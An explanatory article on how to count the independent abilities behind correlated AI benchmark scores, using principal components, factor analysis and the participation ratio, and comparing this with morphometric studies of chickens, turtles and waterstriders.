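# Correlated benchmark scores and the few independent abilities behind them: a comparison with body measurements

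## What correlated measurements are and how to count the independent quantities in them

Morphometrics is the measurement of the size and shape of living things. Traditionally, a biologist takes lengths, widths and masses from many specimens and compares the specimens on each measurement. An animal with a long tibia (the shin bone) usually also has a long femur (the thigh bone) and a long humerus and ulna in the forelimb, and even measurements of its head tend to be large. *Multivariate Allometry* (Klingenberg 1996) describes most measurements on organisms as highly correlated with one another. If a biologist records twenty lengths on each animal, much of the information in them is about how big the animal is, so they amount to fewer than twenty independent facts.

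Developers of AI models also publish many measurements of each model, normally in a table of benchmark scores when they release it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 models with a table of seventeen rows, under headings such as agentic coding, computer use, long context and cybersecurity. Fifteen of the rows are single benchmarks, and the other two are composite indices, each of which combines several benchmark scores into one number. One model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the highest score in fourteen of the seventeen rows. That count is not a neutral measure of the model, because the developer chose the rows. It also raises the biologist's problem, since seventeen rows may hold far fewer than seventeen independent pieces of information.

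### Correlation and covariance

A benchmark suite is a set of tests whose scores a developer or evaluator reports together for each model. The scores fill a score matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. (Google DeepMind prints its table the other way round, with the models across the top.)

The correlation between two benchmarks measures how closely their scores rise and fall together from model to model. It is the average, across models, of the product of each model's two standardised scores. A standardised score is the model's score minus the benchmark's mean, divided by the benchmark's standard deviation, so it shows how far the model is above or below average. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

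The five models in the Gemini 4 table give a small example of how widely correlations between benchmarks can vary. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending business, and its score is its bank balance in dollars. These scores have a correlation of 0.76 with scores on GraphWalks, which tests search through very long texts, but only 0.02 with scores on OSWorld-2.1, which tests operating a computer. Five models are far too few to make either figure reliable.

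Benchmark analysts often prefer a rank correlation, which applies the same calculation to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Ranks don't change when scores flatten out near a benchmark's maximum. Vending-Bench 2 and GraphWalks rank the five models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Covariance is the average product without the division by standard deviations, so it keeps the original units. A covariance matrix has one row and one column for each benchmark, with each benchmark's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair off it. A correlation matrix has the same layout, with 1s on the diagonal and correlations elsewhere. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, warns that the variables with the largest variance dominate a covariance matrix. In the Gemini 4 table, the standard deviation is about 4,600 for the vending benchmark's dollar balances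 and about 13 for the GraphWalks scores, so an analysis of covariances would reflect the dollar balances almost entirely. The correlation matrix is therefore better for benchmarks on different scales. Biologists, whose length measurements share a unit, often use the covariances of logarithms.

The remaining statistical examples all use one invented suite of three mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks. Any two benchmarks from the same group correlate at 0.79, and any two from different groups correlate at 0.68. These are the median correlations that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found for pairs of benchmarks within and between categories.

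| | Math 1 | Math 2 | Math 3 | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Math 2 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Math 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Code 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Code 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Code 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1 |

### Principal components

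We can plot each model as a point in a space with six axes, one for each benchmark. The points form a long, thin cloud because a model that scores high on one benchmark usually scores high on the others. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the cloud would be round. Principal component analysis finds the axes of the cloud, starting with the longest.

Algebraically, a principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. The first component uses the weights that give this sum the largest possible variance across models, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance possible with its axis at right angles to all the earlier axes. Klingenberg uses Pythagoras' theorem to show that the line of greatest variance is also the line that passes closest to the points. Each point's distance from the centre of the cloud is fixed, so the farther the point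 lies from the centre along the line, the closer it is to the line.

The weights of a component are an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the component's variance is the corresponding eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix scales every number in it by the same constant, which is the eigenvalue. The correlations in the six-benchmark suite are regular enough to work out two eigenvalues by hand. If all six benchmarks have the same weight, the eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the matrix, 1 + 0.79 + 0.79 + 0.68 + 0.68 + 0.68 = 4.62. If the coding benchmarks' weights are made negative, the three 0.68s are subtracted instead of added, and the eigenvalue is 0.54.

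| Component | Weights | Calculation | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six benchmarks equal | 1 + 2 × 0.79 + 3 × 0.68 | 4.62 | 77% |
| 2 | Mathematics plus, coding minus | 1 + 2 × 0.79 − 3 × 0.68 | 0.54 | 9% |
| 3 to 6 | Contrasts between benchmarks of one group | 1 − 0.79 | 0.21 each | 3.5% each |

The eigenvalues add up to 6, since each of the six standardised benchmarks has a variance of 1. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by 6. The first component amounts to a model's average score over the six benchmarks, and the second is the gap between its mathematics and coding scores.

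A loading measures how strongly one score depends on a component or factor. For a component of a correlation matrix, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the component, and it equals the benchmark's weight times the square root of the component's eigenvalue. Each benchmark in the example has a loading of 0.88 on the first component. On the second, the loadings are 0.30 for the mathematics benchmarks and −0.30 for the coding benchmarks. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the component captures, which is 77% for the first component and 9% for the second.

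### Factor analysis

Principal component analysis rearranges the scores and assumes nothing about where they come from. Factor analysis starts from a model of their origin. In Del Giudice's summary, it assumes that unobserved variables determine the correlations among the observed ones, while principal components are just combinations of the original scores. For a mathematics benchmark in the example, the model could read:

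score = 0.82 × shared factor + 0.33 × mathematics factor + specific part

The shared factor is the dimension on which all six scores rise together. The mathematics factor is a group factor, common to three of the scores, and the coding benchmarks have their own. The specific part belongs to a single benchmark and includes measurement error. If the factors are uncorrelated, the variances add up to 1: 0.82² is about 0.68, 0.33² is about 0.11, and the specific part supplies the remaining 0.21. Two benchmarks from different groups have only the shared factor in common, so they correlate at 0.68. Two from the same group also have the group factor in common, so they correlate at 0.68 + 0.11 = 0.79.

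The shared factor accounts for 68% of the variance, but the first principal component captured 77%. The component is an average of six actual scores, and averaging does not completely remove the other sources of variance. Of the 77 percentage points, 68 come from the shared factor, 5.5 from the two group factors and 3.5 from the specific parts. A first component therefore slightly overestimates how much the tests have in common.

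The same matrix also fits an account with no shared factor. In this account there is one mathematics ability and one coding ability, each benchmark has a loading of 0.89 on its own ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.86. This reproduces every correlation in the table exactly. The analyst has to choose between describing a shared factor with two group factors and describing two correlated abilities, because the correlations are consistent with both. A good fit also does not show that the factors cause the scores.

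The specific part of a score's variance can include both measurement error and something real that only that test measures. Reliability is the share of a score's total variance that is not measurement error. If the reliability of Math 1 were 0.90, its specific variance of 0.21 would consist of 0.10 from error and 0.11 from something real that only Math 1 tests. The correlation matrix alone is not enough to separate the two. Separating them requires repeated measurements or several comparable parts of the same test.

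### The participation ratio

A spectrum of six eigenvalues is awkward to report. Several fields condense it into an effective dimensionality: the number of uncorrelated, equally large dimensions that would produce the same overall amount of correlation. The commonest version for AI benchmarks is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₚ²),

where the λs are the eigenvalues and p is the number of benchmarks. If one component holds all the variance the ratio is 1, and if all p components hold equal amounts it is p. The example gives 6² / (4.62² + 0.54² + 4 × 0.21²) = 36 / 21.81, or 1.65. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, brought the measure to AI evaluation from condensed-matter physics and neuroscience, where it has a longer history.

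The formula has a convenient shortcut. The squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the same total as the squares of all its entries. The diagonal contributes p, and each of the p(p − 1) other entries contributes a squared correlation. If all the correlations equal the same number r, the ratio becomes

p² / (p + p(p − 1)r²) = p / (1 + (p − 1)r²).

As p grows, this rises towards 1/r² but never reaches it. At r = 0.73, Epoch AI's median over all pairs, six benchmarks give 1.64, fifteen give 1.77 and a hundred give 1.86, against a limit of 1.88. Adding eighty-five more benchmarks of the same kind to a suite of fifteen therefore adds less than a tenth of a dimension. The limit is higher when correlations are weaker (4 at r = 0.5 and about 11 at r = 0.3), so only tests that correlate less with the rest can raise it.

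With unequal correlations, the formula still holds if r² stands for the average squared correlation. The participation ratio's main weakness is that it depends on the correlations only through this average. Six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.726, with no groups among them, also have a participation ratio of 1.65, so the ratio cannot distinguish a suite with a mathematics group and a coding group from one with no groups. Del Giudice similarly notes that a cloud of points with an effective dimensionality of 2 may look nothing like a flat disc.

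The value also depends on the index. The participation ratio belongs to a family of indices that treat the eigenvalue shares as probabilities and measure how evenly they are spread. A version based on Shannon entropy, the standard measure of spread in information theory, gives small components more weight than the participation ratio does, and its value for the six-benchmark suite is 2.43. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one ignores the small components and gives 1.30. Del Giudice recommends the Shannon version for general use and the participation ratio for a cautious estimate or a reasonable lower bound.

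Sha and Zhao, by contrast, describe the participation ratio as an upper bound on how much a benchmark measures. Much of the difference comes from the data. They work mainly with pass-or-fail results on single questions, and such coarse scores weaken the correlations and, by their estimate, roughly double the ratio. The upper-bound reading can fail for whole-benchmark scores. For example, the invented suite has two abilities, mathematics and coding, but its ratio is below 2. Sha and Zhao treat the ratio as a screening statistic for redundancy, not as a literal count of factors.

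Measurement error weakens correlations, which raises the ratio and makes a noisy suite look broader than it is. If every benchmark in the example had a reliability of 0.90, correcting for the error would raise the correlations to 0.88 and 0.76 and lower the ratio from 1.65 to 1.41. A small number of models lowers the ratio, because chance alone produces some correlation. For a table of pure noise with T tests and N models, Sha and Zhao give an expected ratio of about TN / (T + N), so six unrelated benchmarks and twenty models would give roughly 4.6, not 6. The ratio also cannot exceed the smaller of T and N, so a suite with three scores cannot show more than three dimensions, even if its questions require more abilities than that.

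### Deciding how many components to keep

Analysts who want a whole number need a rule for deciding which components are meaningful. The oldest common one, the Kaiser–Guttman rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1, so a component that passes carries more variance than a single benchmark. *A Note on Using Eigenvalues in Dimensionality Assessment* (Zopluoglu and Davenport, 2017) cites surveys of psychology journals in which this rule was the most popular method. The rule is also the default in most factor analysis programs.

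The rule doesn't account for the chance correlations that uncorrelated variables show in any finite sample, which push some of their eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real score matrix, computes the eigenvalues of each, and averages the largest eigenvalues across tables, then the second-largest, and so on. The analyst keeps a component of the real data only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random average of the same rank. Many users now take the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead, because using the average keeps too many false components.

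Both methods keep only one component in the six-benchmark suite, even though the suite was designed to have a mathematics factor and a coding factor. The first eigenvalue, 4.62, is above both methods' thresholds. The second is 0.54, while the second-largest eigenvalue of random data with six columns is above 1.

The second component failed a test of size, but the difference it describes is far from negligible. When each benchmark is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the gap between a model's mathematics average and its coding average has a standard deviation of 0.6. About three-fifths of the variance of that gap comes from the group factors, and the rest is specific variance that remains after averaging three tests per group. The component looks small because the shared factor accounts for so much of the total variance, which is fixed at 6.

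Adding more models would not help parallel analysis find the missed component. Caron (2019), in *Minimum average partial correlation and parallel analysis*, simulated data sets of nine variables in three groups, with between 16 and 512 cases each. In some set-ups with correlated groups, a larger sample made parallel analysis less likely to find all three components. Caron attributes this to the third eigenvalue of the underlying population, which was only 0.81 to 0.86. In a small sample, such an eigenvalue sometimes exceeds the threshold by chance, while in a large one it settles near its true value. In the benchmark example, the observed eigenvalue would settle at 0.54 and the random one at 1.

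The Kaiser–Guttman rule can give more dimensions for a larger suite of benchmarks even when the abilities behind them are the same. With m tests in each group and the same correlations as before, the second eigenvalue is 0.21 + 0.11m, which first exceeds 1 when each group has eight tests. Under the rule, a suite of sixteen benchmarks would therefore have two dimensions and a suite of six only one. With three tests per group, the second eigenvalue would exceed 1 only if the correlation between mathematics and coding fell below 0.53.

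Zopluoglu and Davenport show the same effect with nine variables and three equally strong factors. When each variable depends on only one factor and the factors are uncorrelated, the leading eigenvalues are 1.98, 1.98 and 1.98, and the Kaiser–Guttman rule correctly keeps three components. When each variable also has loadings of 0.20 and 0.30 on the other two factors, the eigenvalues become 4.14, 0.90 and 0.90, and the rule keeps only one. Adding a modest correlation of 0.2 between the factors changes them to 5.45, 0.68 and 0.68. Most benchmarks probably have secondary loadings of 0.20 to 0.30, which many analysts would dismiss as trivial. A coding test, for example, also involves reading instructions and reasoning about numbers.

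Simulations of parallel analysis give similar results, though they tested different versions of the method. *Problems with parallel analysis in data sets with oblique simple structure* (Beauducel, 2001) found that parallel analysis tended to keep too few components when the data had eight or twelve correlated ones, even when the variables were clearly grouped. Zopluoglu and Davenport tested a variant that applies the random comparison to common factors, excluding the variance specific to each variable from the eigenvalues. They generated 1,000 data sets for each condition, with fifteen variables and three factors. With 100 cases and a correlation of 0.4 between the factors, the method found all three factors in 98.3% of the data sets. At a correlation of 0.7, it found all three in only 22.1% and just one in 43.0%. With 500 cases, it found all three every time, even at 0.7.

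The common-factor variant can therefore recover what the component version misses, given enough data. In the benchmark example, subtracting the specific variance of 0.21 from each diagonal entry leaves eigenvalues of 4.41 and 0.33 and four zeros. In a very large sample, the random threshold for this variant approaches zero, so the 0.33 eigenvalue would exceed it. But the mathematics and coding abilities in the example correlate at 0.86, more strongly than any factors in the simulation, and score matrices often cover few models. Several of those that Sha and Zhao collected have fewer than sixty. A revised form of parallel analysis, which builds the factors already found into the random data before testing for the next, did better with small samples. It identified all three factors in 95.1% of the data sets with 100 cases and a factor correlation of 0.7, though it too was unreliable where variables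 depended on several factors at once.

In the scree test, you plot the eigenvalues in order and look for the point where they level off. This would easily pick up the second component in the example, because its eigenvalue of 0.54 is well above the four eigenvalues of 0.21. In real data, the small eigenvalues spread out by chance, and two people can see the bend in different places. Zopluoglu and Davenport advise treating any count based on eigenvalues as a lower bound and comparing it with models that have more factors and allow the factors to correlate.

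## What measurements of animals show about size

The geneticist Sewall Wright faced this choice between one factor and several in 1932, when he analyzed six measurements from each of 276 leghorn chickens: the length and width of the skull, the humerus and ulna of the wing, and the femur and tibia of the leg. *The Inappropriate Symmetries of Multivariate Statistical Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* (Bookstein, 2016) prints the full table of correlations, which closely resembles the table for the invented benchmark suite. All fifteen correlations are positive, from 0.53 for skull width and femur to 0.94 for the two wing bones. The first eigenvalue is 4.57, or 76% of the variance, compared with 4.62 and 77% for the benchmark suite. The participation ratio is 1.67, compared with 1.65 for the suite.

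The second eigenvalue is only 0.71, so both the Kaiser–Guttman rule and parallel analysis would keep a single component. Wright instead looked for factors that matched the anatomy. He divided the variation into general, group and special factors, which correspond to the shared factor, the group factors and the specific parts of a benchmark suite. General size affects all six measurements, and the skull, wing and leg each have a group factor that affects only the two measurements of that body part. Squaring the loadings gives the shares of variance in the last three columns.

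| Measurement | Loading on general size | Loading on group factor | General size | Group factor | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull length | 0.636 | 0.468 (skull) | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Skull width | 0.583 | 0.468 (skull) | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Humerus | 0.958 | 0.182 (wing) | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Ulna | 0.947 | 0.182 (wing) | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Femur | 0.914 | 0.269 (leg) | 84% | 7% | 9% |
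| Tibia | 0.932 | 0.269 (leg) | 87% | 7% | 6% |

The loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.02. Skull length and humerus share only general size, so their predicted correlation is 0.636 × 0.958 = 0.61, and the observed value is 0.615. Skull length and skull width also share the skull factor, which raises their predicted correlation from 0.37 to 0.59, close to the observed 0.584.

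Principal components describe the same chickens less naturally. The second component has weights of −0.54 and −0.70 on the skull measurements and between 0.19 and 0.28 on the limb bones, so it contrasts small-headed, long-limbed birds with large-headed, short-limbed ones. Every later component must also be a contrast, because it has to be at right angles to the first, whose weights are all positive. Wright objected that biological processes rarely work this way. Bookstein agrees, and thinks a gene or group of genes is much more likely to affect one region of the body than to shrink the skull while lengthening every limb bone.

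The evidence for the three group factors is uneven. The skull factor accounts for more than a fifth of the variance of each skull measurement. The wing and leg factors depend on much smaller differences between correlations. The two wing bones, for example, correlate at 0.94 with each other and at about 0.88 with the leg bones. Wright also needed to know in advance which measurements belonged together. The loadings within each pair are equal because two loadings had to be estimated from a single correlation. He acknowledged that the data were not enough to identify how the group factors act during development.

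Wright's choice of measurements also shaped the general factor. Four of the six were of limb bones and correlate strongly with one another, so general size in this analysis is close to limb length. Four skull measurements and two limb measurements would probably have produced a general factor closer to skull size.

### Huxley's growth law

Wright's correlations show how closely the bones keep pace with one another, but not whether a large chicken has the same proportions as a small one. The study of how proportions change with size is called allometry. The biologist Julian Huxley gave it its basic formula, also in 1932, after plotting pairs of measurements from growing animals. The points often followed a curve that became a straight line when he took the logarithms of both measurements. The formula is

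y = bxᵃ, or log y = log b + a log x,

where x and y are two measurements and a and b are constants. The exponent a is the slope of the straight line. The law follows if y always grows a times as fast as x in percentage terms. For example, if a leg lengthens by 2% whenever the trunk lengthens by 1%, then a is 2, and the leg becomes four times as long while the trunk doubles.

When a = 1, the two parts grow in proportion, which biologists call isometry. When a is above 1, y grows faster than x (positive allometry), and when a is between 0 and 1, y grows more slowly (negative allometry). In humans, the long bones of the limbs show positive allometry relative to height, while the head shows negative allometry. Whenever a is positive, both parts get bigger, so their measurements correlate positively. A negative exponent would mean that one part shrinks as the other grows, as the gills and tail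 of a tadpole do during metamorphosis, but Klingenberg notes that this is uncommon in morphometric studies. Because body parts usually grow together, even if at very different rates, a first component with all-positive weights is common in animal measurements.

Pierre Jolicoeur extended Huxley's law to any number of measurements in 1963. If every pair of measurements follows the law, the animals lie along one straight line when the logarithms of their measurements are plotted. Jolicoeur estimated the line's direction from the first principal component of the covariance matrix of the logarithms. The ratio of two measurements' weights on this component is the exponent that relates those measurements.

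In Klingenberg's example of two vole species, skull length, width and height had weights of about 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Width therefore grows in proportion to length, and height grows as the square root of length. A skull twice as long as another is twice as wide but only about 1.4 times as high. If all three dimensions grew in proportion, each weight would be 1/√3, or 0.58.

### Covariances of logarithms

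A correlation matrix would hide the flattening of the voles' skulls. Suppose every skull lies exactly on the line with weights 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The logarithms of length and width then each have four times the variance of the logarithm of height, and this difference tilts the line. A correlation matrix removes the difference by making the three variances equal. Because no skull departs from the line, all the correlations are 1, and the first component has equal weights of 0.58. Proportional growth gives the same weights, so the correlation matrix falsely shows isometry.

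In real data, the weights from a correlation matrix do differ, but only because some measurements scatter more widely around the line than others. Wright's loadings come from correlations, so the skull's loadings of about 0.6 show that skull size follows general size loosely, not that the skull grows more slowly than the limbs. Benchmark loadings calculated from correlations have the same limitation. A high loading shows that a score follows the shared factor closely, and a benchmark on which models improve by 5 points can have the same loading as one on which they improve by 50.

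Logarithms are useful because growth is largely multiplicative, so percentage changes are easier to compare across body parts than changes in millimetres. They also remove the effect of the unit, since switching from millimetres to centimetres only subtracts a constant from each logarithm. Huxley's argument from growth rates justifies using logarithms for growing animals. Klingenberg finds them harder to justify in theory for differences among adults or among species. The main reason to use them there is the practical one that they often make relationships straighter and variances more even.

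### Painted turtles and waterstriders

In 1960, Jolicoeur and James Mosimann published one of the best-known analyses of size by principal components. They had measured the carapace (upper shell) of 48 painted turtles from one local population. The data are public. The copy in adeverse, *Morphological Study of the Painted Turtle*, gives the length, maximum width and height of each shell in millimetres, and another copy, *turtles*, lists 24 males and 24 females.

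*Some Case Studies of the Statistical Analysis of Sexual Dimorphism* (Reyment, 1969) gives the eigenvalues for each sex, calculated from the covariances of the raw lengths as in the original study.

| Turtles | First eigenvalue (mm²) | Second | Third | Share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sex | 195.27 | 3.69 | 1.10 | 97.6% |
| The other sex | 680.41 | 6.50 | 2.86 | 98.6% |

The standard deviations (the square roots of the eigenvalues) for the two sexes of turtle are 14 and 26 millimetres along the size axis, and about 2.5 millimetres or less in every direction at right angles to it. The three measurements therefore contain little more than one independent quantity, with participation ratios of 1.05 and 1.03. In both sexes, the small second component mainly separates long, narrow shells from short, wide ones.

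Reyment repeated the analysis with logarithms, and the first component still held 96% and 98% of the variance in the two sexes. Its weights also give growth exponents relative to length. The exponents for width are 0.75 in one sex and 0.78 in the other, so longer shells are proportionally narrower in both. The exponents for height are 0.76 and 0.99, so longer shells are proportionally flatter in one sex but keep almost the same ratio of height to length in the other. One dimension can therefore fit the measurements almost perfectly even when shape changes considerably, because the shape changes with size.

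Reyment nevertheless preferred the raw data for these turtles. He was comparing the sexes, and he thought logarithms might obscure the differences between them when all the measurements came from one structure. Logarithms are still necessary for growth exponents, which were not his main interest.

The size factor is weaker in Klingenberg's own example, which uses waterstriders, insects that live on the surface of water. Klingenberg measured the lengths of the thorax, first antennal segment, middle femur and hind femur in adult males from three subspecies of *Gerris costae*. There were 32 insects from the Swiss Alps, 33 from northern Greece and 28 from the eastern Pyrenees. The first component of the log measurements accounted for 81%, 67% and 76% of the variance, which is typical for adults of one population. The correlations also varied more than the turtles' did. In the Greek sample, the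 lengths of the thorax and the antennal segment correlated at only 0.28.

The difference between turtles and waterstriders may not mean that turtles have more tightly coordinated bodies. When both sets of data are on the same scale (natural logarithms, with variances multiplied by 10,000), the variances suggest another explanation.

| Sample | Measurements | Variance of first component | Variance of all others | Share of first |
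|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterstriders, Alps | 4 | 46 | 11 | 81% |
| Waterstriders, Greece | 4 | 24 | 12 | 67% |
| Waterstriders, Pyrenees | 4 | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| Turtles, one sex | 3 | 233 | 10 | 96% |
| Turtles, the other sex | 3 | 672 | 13 | 98% |

The variation away from the size axis is about the same in all five samples. The turtles have a much larger first component because they vary much more in size. If the Greek waterstriders had varied as much in size as the more variable sex of turtles, with the same scatter around the axis, their first component would have held 98% of the variance instead of 67%. The comparison is rough because the animals and the number of measurements differ. Even so, a first component's share depends on the range of sizes in the sample as well as on how the body parts are coordinated.

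### Adults, growth and species

Klingenberg distinguishes three levels of allometry by why the animals in a sample differ in size. Static allometry is variation among individuals of the same population and age group. The waterstriders are an example, because these insects stop growing when they become adults. Ontogenetic allometry is variation through growth. Evolutionary allometry is variation among species, or along a line of descent in the fossil record.

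Growth produces the strongest size factors. Studies of growing animals often find that one dimension holds most of the variance, sometimes more than 99%. An animal's length can multiply many times between birth and adulthood, which spreads the data widely along the size axis. Fish, for example, can grow by several orders of magnitude. But some structures depart clearly from Huxley's law, and studies of plants have found particularly strong departures.

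To study growth, biologists can measure the same animals repeatedly, different animals at known stages, or a mixture of animals whose stages they don't know. The public turtle data include sex but not age, so nobody can tell from them how much of the size axis reflects growth and how much reflects lasting differences between turtles of the same age.

A single dimension also fits differences among species fairly well if biologists compare animals at similar stages of life. This is easier with birds and insects, which stop growing, than with species that grow throughout life. For species that keep growing, some studies simply assume that their specimens are typical. Shared ancestry also complicates the statistics, because related species are not independent observations.

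A size axis found at one level of variation, such as growth, may not apply at another, such as differences among adults. Most of the comparisons that Klingenberg reviews found similar but not identical patterns across levels, and the studies differed too much in data and methods to support a more general conclusion. Klingenberg gives the example of Barbie dolls, which are smaller than many baby dolls but obviously represent adults. Scaling an adult down does not produce an infant, because proportions change during growth in ways that they do not vary among adults.

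### Size as a summary or as a cause

The size component accounts for 76% of the variation in the chickens' bones. Klingenberg accepts that principal components can "account for" variation, but objects to saying that they cause or explain it. An explanation requires a separate argument about growth or evolution. Biologists have sometimes inferred developmental processes from the correlations among adults, and Klingenberg wants direct observations to support such inferences.

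Factor analysts, including Wright and Bookstein, begin with a causal hypothesis. They draw a path model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. General size has an arrow to every measurement, and each of Wright's group factors has arrows to the measurements of one region of the body. The loadings then estimate how strongly each cause affects the measurements its arrows point to.

A path model can also include differences between populations. Population may affect an insect's overall size, and through it every measurement, or it may affect particular measurements directly. The waterstriders appear to show both effects. Klingenberg removed the shared size axis from the data, using a method T. P. Burnaby proposed in 1966, and calculated the remaining squared Mahalanobis distance between populations, which expresses the gap between two group averages relative to the variation within groups.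 The distance was 2.38 between the Alps and Greece, but 6.55 between the Alps and the Pyrenees. The Greek insects were mostly enlarged versions of the Alpine ones, while the Pyrenean insects were about as large as the Alpine ones but had different proportions.

Loadings on the first principal component and on a general factor are usually similar when all the measurements correlate strongly. They differ when some measurements have much larger specific parts than others. The first component then overstates how closely those measurements follow general size, and the estimate should come from the correlations between different measurements, as Wright's did. His skull measurements have specific parts of 38% and 44%, compared with 5% to 9% for the limb bones. Skull width has a loading of 0.70 on the first principal component but only 0.58 on Wright's general factor, while the humerus has loadings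 of 0.95 and 0.96.

A correlation matrix alone cannot establish that size is a common cause of different body measurements, but biologists have some of the other evidence needed. Bookstein points out that they can measure body size independently by weighing an animal, and can change it experimentally through diet. They can therefore compare an estimate of general size from the bones with weight or age. Klingenberg mentions experiments that changed the size of eggs or embryos, or altered an animal's genes, to study how allometric variation arises. Such work makes it reasonable to treat size as a common cause, or at least as a close proxy for growth processes that affect the whole body.

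### Conditions for a single size factor

Measurements need to be on comparable scales, and taking logarithms of lengths does not guarantee this. A large second component may therefore reflect one erratic measurement rather than a second dimension of the body. Reyment took eight carapace and claw measurements from 55 male shore crabs. The logarithm of left claw width had a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 for the other seven, and correlated weakly with them, at 0.27 to 0.45. The second component accounted for 26% of the variance and consisted mostly of this measurement. In 21 females, whose left claws were no more variable than their other parts, the second component accounted for only 10%. Reyment found the males' claw variation surprising and did not explain it.

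Overlapping measurements have the opposite effect. In Reyment's data on female brine shrimps, the first component accounts for 99.95% of the variance, but the three measurements are body length, abdomen length and the length of the prosoma, the front part of the body. On average, the last two add up to the first, so the data could hardly have contained more than two independent quantities, however the shrimps varied. A benchmark table would have the same built-in redundancy if it listed a composite index beside the benchmarks that make up the index.

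The sample should also come from a known level of variation. If a biologist pools young and adult animals, or several populations, the first component mixes differences within groups with differences between them. Klingenberg warns that unnoticed groups, such as two sexes or two species that look alike, can invalidate a whole analysis. The equivalent groups are less obvious for AI models, because one table may contain small and large models, successive versions and products of different developers.

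Finally, a single factor can describe all the groups only if they share one size axis. In the waterstriders, the first components of the three populations differed in direction by 12 to 21 degrees. The exponent for the middle femur relative to the thorax was 1.08 in the Alpine sample and 1.96 in the Greek one. To test whether chance could produce such differences, Klingenberg rotated the data so that all three populations had identical axes, then drew 5,000 sets of random samples from them. None of the angles was statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons. A common axis accounted for 80%, 66% and 73% of the variance in the three populations, almost as much as the separate axes did.

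This is limited support for a shared axis, because the samples were small and even a 25-degree angle between the axes of the Greek and Pyrenean insects would have passed the test. The turtles lie much closer to a line, which makes its direction easier to estimate. The log size axes of the two sexes are only 6.5 degrees apart, yet the difference was highly significant in Reyment's test. That test overstates the certainty because it treats one sex's axis as if it came from a very large sample, but the different exponents for height also suggest that the axes differ. Klingenberg considers size correction impossible when groups really have different axes, since a correction that suits one group will distort the others.

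## Studies that compare benchmark totals across models

A score matrix lists each model's total score on each benchmark, much as a table of bone lengths lists each animal's measurements. Since 2023, several research groups have analysed such matrices with the methods that Wright and Jolicoeur applied to animals. All find that most scores rise together, but they disagree about how many factors underlie the scores, reporting one, three or eight.

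### Three factors in 2023, one general factor in 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of large language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). It used results for 29 models, the newest from January 2023, taken from HELM, a public project that runs many models on the same tasks. The researchers dropped tasks with missing results or no clear cognitive purpose, which left 27 tasks, ranging from school arithmetic to summarising news articles. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56.

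A factor analysis of 29 language models' scores on 27 tasks found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It used the Hull method, which weighs fit against complexity, to choose the number of factors. Together the three accounted for about 82% of the variance, but the factor model fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index, which approaches 1 when the factors reproduce the correlations between tasks, was 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. Twenty-seven tasks have 351 pairwise correlations, which is a lot to estimate from 29 language models. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, sorted the tasks in nearly the same way, though it used the same data.

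The names fit the factors loosely. The largest loadings on "reasoning" belong to a test of truthfulness (1.03) and a set of questions about social bias (1.01), while questions from the law school admission test load at only 0.46. The language modelling factor consists mainly of three tests of predicting text and one of grammar. Eight of the 29 models had instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. This tuning correlated at −0.50 with the language modelling factor and at 0.44 with the reasoning factor. Some of the separation between the two factors may therefore come from mixing two kinds of model in one sample, as a biologist might mix two sexes or species.

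Finding three factors does not rule out a general factor underlying all of them. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22 with each other. A single general factor would produce these correlations if its loadings were 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. Three correlations are too few to test that model, and the confidence interval for the smallest correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

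Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. All the correlations were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73, whereas the mean for human cognitive tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50. The participation ratio of their correlation matrix is 1.69, almost the same as the 1.67 for Wright's chickens.

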